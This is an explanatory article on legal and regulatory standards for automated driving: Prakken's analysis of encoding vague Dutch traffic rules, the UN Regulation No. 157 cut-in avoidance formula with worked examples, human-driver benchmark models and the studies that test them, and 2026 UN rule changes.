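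### Prakken's doubts about encoding traffic law

Prakken considers conflicts between rules the easier part of the problem, at least in Dutch law, which settles many of them explicitly. A police officer's instructions override traffic signs and rules, and temporary signs override permanent ones. Existing logics can represent these priorities. His doubts are about vague terms and unforeseen exceptions. Software that reasons from rules cannot recognise that a situation needs a new exception unless someone has programmed it to do so.

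A broad exception would remove the need to list every case, but the car would have to decide when the exception applies. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. Prakken reads it as an implicit exception to the more detailed rules when following them would endanger or impede traffic. Taken literally, this could mean that the ban on crossing the line no longer applies whenever a waiting car holds up the drivers behind it. Yet Prakken describes passing a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden as illegal but socially acceptable if nobody is approaching. A programmer would have to choose between these readings without an answer from the logic.

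A car probably can't learn the answer from court decisions either. Prakken finds Dutch case law on traffic liability too sparse and inconsistent to yield reliable instructions, whether by legal reasoning or by statistics.

More practically, Prakken suggests that the car doesn't need the full meaning of a vague term, only a policy that complies with it. For the van, the policy might be to cross the line only if the van has stood still for 30 s and the car can see that the opposite lane is clear for 200 m. Industry and government could agree on such policies as standards. A cautious policy would leave the car waiting in some cases where the law allows it to pass, and excessive caution can itself be illegal. Police in California stopped one of Google's self-driving cars for travelling at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Prakken thinks the same behaviour would break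 Article 5 in the Netherlands.

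## When a UN regulation does not require the car to avoid a cut-in

Prakken suggested that industry and government agree on numerical policies for vague legal terms. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) already gives one such policy legal force. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while a human stays ready to take over, and it gives a formula for when the system must avoid a vehicle that cuts in. If a vehicle cuts in slightly closer than the formula's limit, the system no longer has this duty, even if a better driver or a faster machine could have avoided the crash.

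### The formula

The system must avoid the collision if three conditions are all true:

1. The other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps its speed.
2. Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before its nearest front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking.
3. At that moment, the time to collision (TTC) satisfies

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the difference between the two speeds. The TTC is the gap divided by this difference, which gives the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed. The formula assumes that the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the 0.35 s covers both perceiving the danger and building up the braking.

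Multiplying both sides by v_rel turns the limit into a distance. The gap must be larger than v_rel × 0.35 s, which the ego vehicle closes before it brakes, plus v_rel² / (2 × 6 m/s²), which it closes while slowing to the other vehicle's speed. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h):

| | Other vehicle at 20 m/s | Other vehicle at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in speed | 10 m/s | 20 m/s |
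| TTC limit | 1.18 s | 2.02 s |
| Gap at that limit | 11.8 m | 40.3 m |

### Just below the limit

Suppose the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s cuts in 38 m ahead. The TTC is 1.9 s, so the formula does not require the ego vehicle to avoid a collision. If the ego vehicle responds exactly as the formula assumes, it hits the other vehicle at a relative speed of 5.3 m/s.

Harder braking would prevent this crash. One of the regulation's models of a human driver brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². At that rate, with the same 0.35 s delay, the ego vehicle needs only 33.3 m.

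Responding earlier would also prevent the collision. The formula uses the gap when the other vehicle is already over the line, but by then its sideways movement must have been visible for 0.72 s. A car that responds as soon as the movement becomes visible can brake at 6 m/s² and still avoid the other vehicle, provided the gap at the line would have been more than 26 m without the early response.

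Under the first condition, the formula applies only if the driver who cuts in keeps a steady speed, even though one who cuts in and then brakes is more dangerous. Another paragraph requires the system to avoid a collision with a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. Neither paragraph therefore requires the system to avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in too close and then brakes.

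### The duties that remain

In addition to the formula, a general requirement obliges the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. This requirement is almost the same as rule 5 of RSS. Read literally, it still requires the ego vehicle to avoid the vehicle 38 m ahead if it can.

The United Nations text adds several duties for cases outside the formula:

- The system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.
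- If braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent a collision, it must begin an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It must brake as hard as it can if necessary, and it may also swerve.
- It must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

In the example, braking at 6 m/s² cuts the impact speed from 20 to 5.3 m/s, so the duty to reduce harm matters even if the car still crashes.

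These duties are harder to enforce than the formula. An approval authority can check compliance with the formula by measuring a gap and two speeds. To show that a system broke the general requirement, the authority would have to prove that the system could have avoided the collision *safely*, which the regulation does not define numerically. Manufacturers therefore have a stronger reason to design for the formula than for the general requirement.

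### Why the boundary depends on a human driver

The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Its guidance uses a simulated driver of this kind to classify dangerous situations as preventable or unpreventable. It also acknowledges that an automated system may prevent some crashes that are unpreventable by human standards.

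Mattas and colleagues explain the appeal of this method by comparing it with the alternatives. Regulators could set a target for deaths or injuries, which is what policymakers care about, but developers would find it very difficult to prove that a new system meets it. Regulators could instead prescribe how the car must drive, but that might force manufacturers into poor designs. A list of crashes that the car must avoid is easier to test, although it does not show how many crashes the car will prevent overall.

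The cut-in formula allows 0.35 s to react and brake fully, which is too short for any human driver. The regulation's guidance contains two separate driver models, and a manufacturer may use either.

The first model simulates a driver reacting to an emergency. When a vehicle strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then takes 0.6 s to reach 7.6 m/s². The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 s. This is too late if the difference in speed is more than about 26 m/s (93 km/h), so the driver would hit a vehicle even if it had been in view for a long time. The problem could not arise under the original version, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which limited systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows 130 km/h.

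The second model is the Fuzzy Safety Model, which Mattas and colleagues developed at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be partly true, so a gap can be partly unsafe. The model checks whether the other vehicle is likely to reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle has passed. If so, the simulated driver brakes in proportion to the danger.

Suppose again that the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the other at 20 m/s. With the regulation's values, the simulated driver starts to brake gently at a gap of about 110 m and reaches the comfortable limit of 4 m/s² at 71 m. At a gap of 20 m and the same speed difference, the braking starts to rise towards 6 m/s². The formula's limit for these speeds is 11.8 m.

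### Comparing four models

Before the second model became part of the regulation, Mattas and colleagues compared it with the cut-in formula, the first driver model and a version of RSS. They turned each into a simulated driver and classified a cut-in as preventable if that driver avoided a crash.

The simulated cut-ins covered ego speeds from 10 to 130 km/h. For each pair of speeds, the researchers varied the starting distance and the sideways speed of the other vehicle, which gave 1,080 combinations. The formula and the first driver model classified similar cases as unpreventable. RSS and the fuzzy model prevented more of the crashes in which the other vehicle started far ahead and moved over slowly, because they responded before the TTC became short.

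RSS also needed slightly less space than the fuzzy model, partly because Mattas and colleagues let the RSS car brake at up to 7.6 m/s² but limited the fuzzy model to 6 m/s².

In one group of cases, RSS caused a crash that the ego vehicle would have avoided by keeping its speed. Suppose the ego vehicle is moving at 60 km/h, and another vehicle 20 m ahead in the next lane is moving at 10 km/h. The sideways gap between them is 1.6 m, and the other vehicle is closing it at 0.5 m/s, so the gap closes after 3.2 s. If both vehicles are 4.5 m long and the ego vehicle keeps its speed, it is completely past after 2.1 s. If it instead brakes at 7.6 m/s² after 0.75 s, it is still partly alongside the other vehicle when the gap closes, and they collide.

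This is a fault in the simulated version more than in RSS itself, whose basic rules require only a sideways response in such a case. Mattas and colleagues added braking for cases where that response does not restore a safe distance. The added braking causes these crashes but also helps RSS prevent others.

The other three models were also tested in two situations where the cut-in formula does not apply. When the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, all three avoided every crash at 60 km/h, but each failed in a few cases at 110 km/h. When the car ahead braked sharply, only RSS failed, in a few cases at very high speed where that car braked much harder than the assumed 6 m/s².

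### Tests on recorded traffic

Mattas and colleagues then applied the models to drone recordings of German motorways. They selected the 99 most severe cut-ins, in which the time to collision fell to 5 s or less. None ended in a crash, so a good model should classify them all as preventable. To check whether the models were too cautious, they also examined 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes.

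| | Cut-in formula | First driver model | RSS version | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cut-ins wrongly called unpreventable (of 99) | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs in which the model braked without a cut-in | 0 | 3 | 786 | 15,782 |

The real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s² in the cut-ins that the formula and the first driver model misclassified. Mattas and colleagues attribute this to anticipation. In three recordings they examined, drivers began to slow a few seconds before the other vehicle reached the lane marking.

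The study may slightly underrate the first driver model. In the regulation, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk, so the distance the other vehicle moves sideways in that time depends on its sideways speed. Mattas and colleagues used a fixed distance of 0.72 m, which matches the regulation only at 1.8 m/s, the fastest sideways speed they simulated. At 0.5 m/s, their simulated driver reacts about a second later than the regulation's, which could account for some of the nine errors.

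The perfect scores are also limited evidence of a good model, because a model that braked constantly would get one too. The fuzzy model braked unnecessarily in 6.5% of the pairs and RSS in 0.3%, but the fuzzy model usually braked mildly, whereas RSS braked hard. Mattas and colleagues argue that hard braking would surprise other drivers more. Since the recordings contain no crashes, they cannot show whether a model overestimates what a human driver can do.

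In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested the regulation's two driver models on more dangerous events. They took 38 near-crashes from a study of American volunteers whose cars carried cameras and radar. In each, they removed the real driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let a model take over.

The first model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The fuzzy model generally braked much earlier than the humans, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model does not represent a competent and careful driver, as it is meant to, and that the fuzzy model is overly careful.

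The sample favours the human drivers, because all of them had avoided a crash, whether by skill or luck. It also excludes drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. Even so, a benchmark for competent driving should not crash in situations where ordinary drivers avoided a crash.

A single simulated driver also does not reflect how much human drivers differ. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes estimating the probability that a skilled and attentive human would avoid a given collision. Regulators would still have to choose a threshold, such as 90%, but this would make explicit how good a driver the car has to match.

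### What has changed since

Mattas and colleagues proposed the fuzzy model for the amended regulation, which took effect in January 2023. The regulation sets the model's comfortable braking limit at 4 m/s² instead of the study's 3 m/s², so the simulated driver starts braking later. The three conditions for cut-ins stayed the same when the speed limit rose to 130 km/h.

Later changes have mostly concerned other matters. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises an amendment on lane changes and terminology. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. Neither summary mentions a new cut-in formula.

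At the same meeting, the forum adopted a much broader regulation for automated driving, including driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the regulation is based on a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reported that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

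Countries adopted the same rules under two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that 13 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for them under the agreement that does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

A proposed revision of the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, relies less on a fixed formula and uses the competent and careful driver as a general standard of comparison. Manufacturers would explain how they define that driver and apply the standard. They could combine several methods, none of which is presumed better than the others.

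Under such a standard, a duty need not end abruptly at 40.3 m. But the answer to what a competent driver would have done at 38 m depends on the driver model. One manufacturer could justify its system with a model of a driver who reacts only to emergencies, and another with a model of a driver who slows down early. The approval authority would have to judge whether each model was reasonable, which is harder than checking a measured gap against a formula.

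National rules may be more specific. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements for both systems that need a human ready to take over and more highly automated ones.
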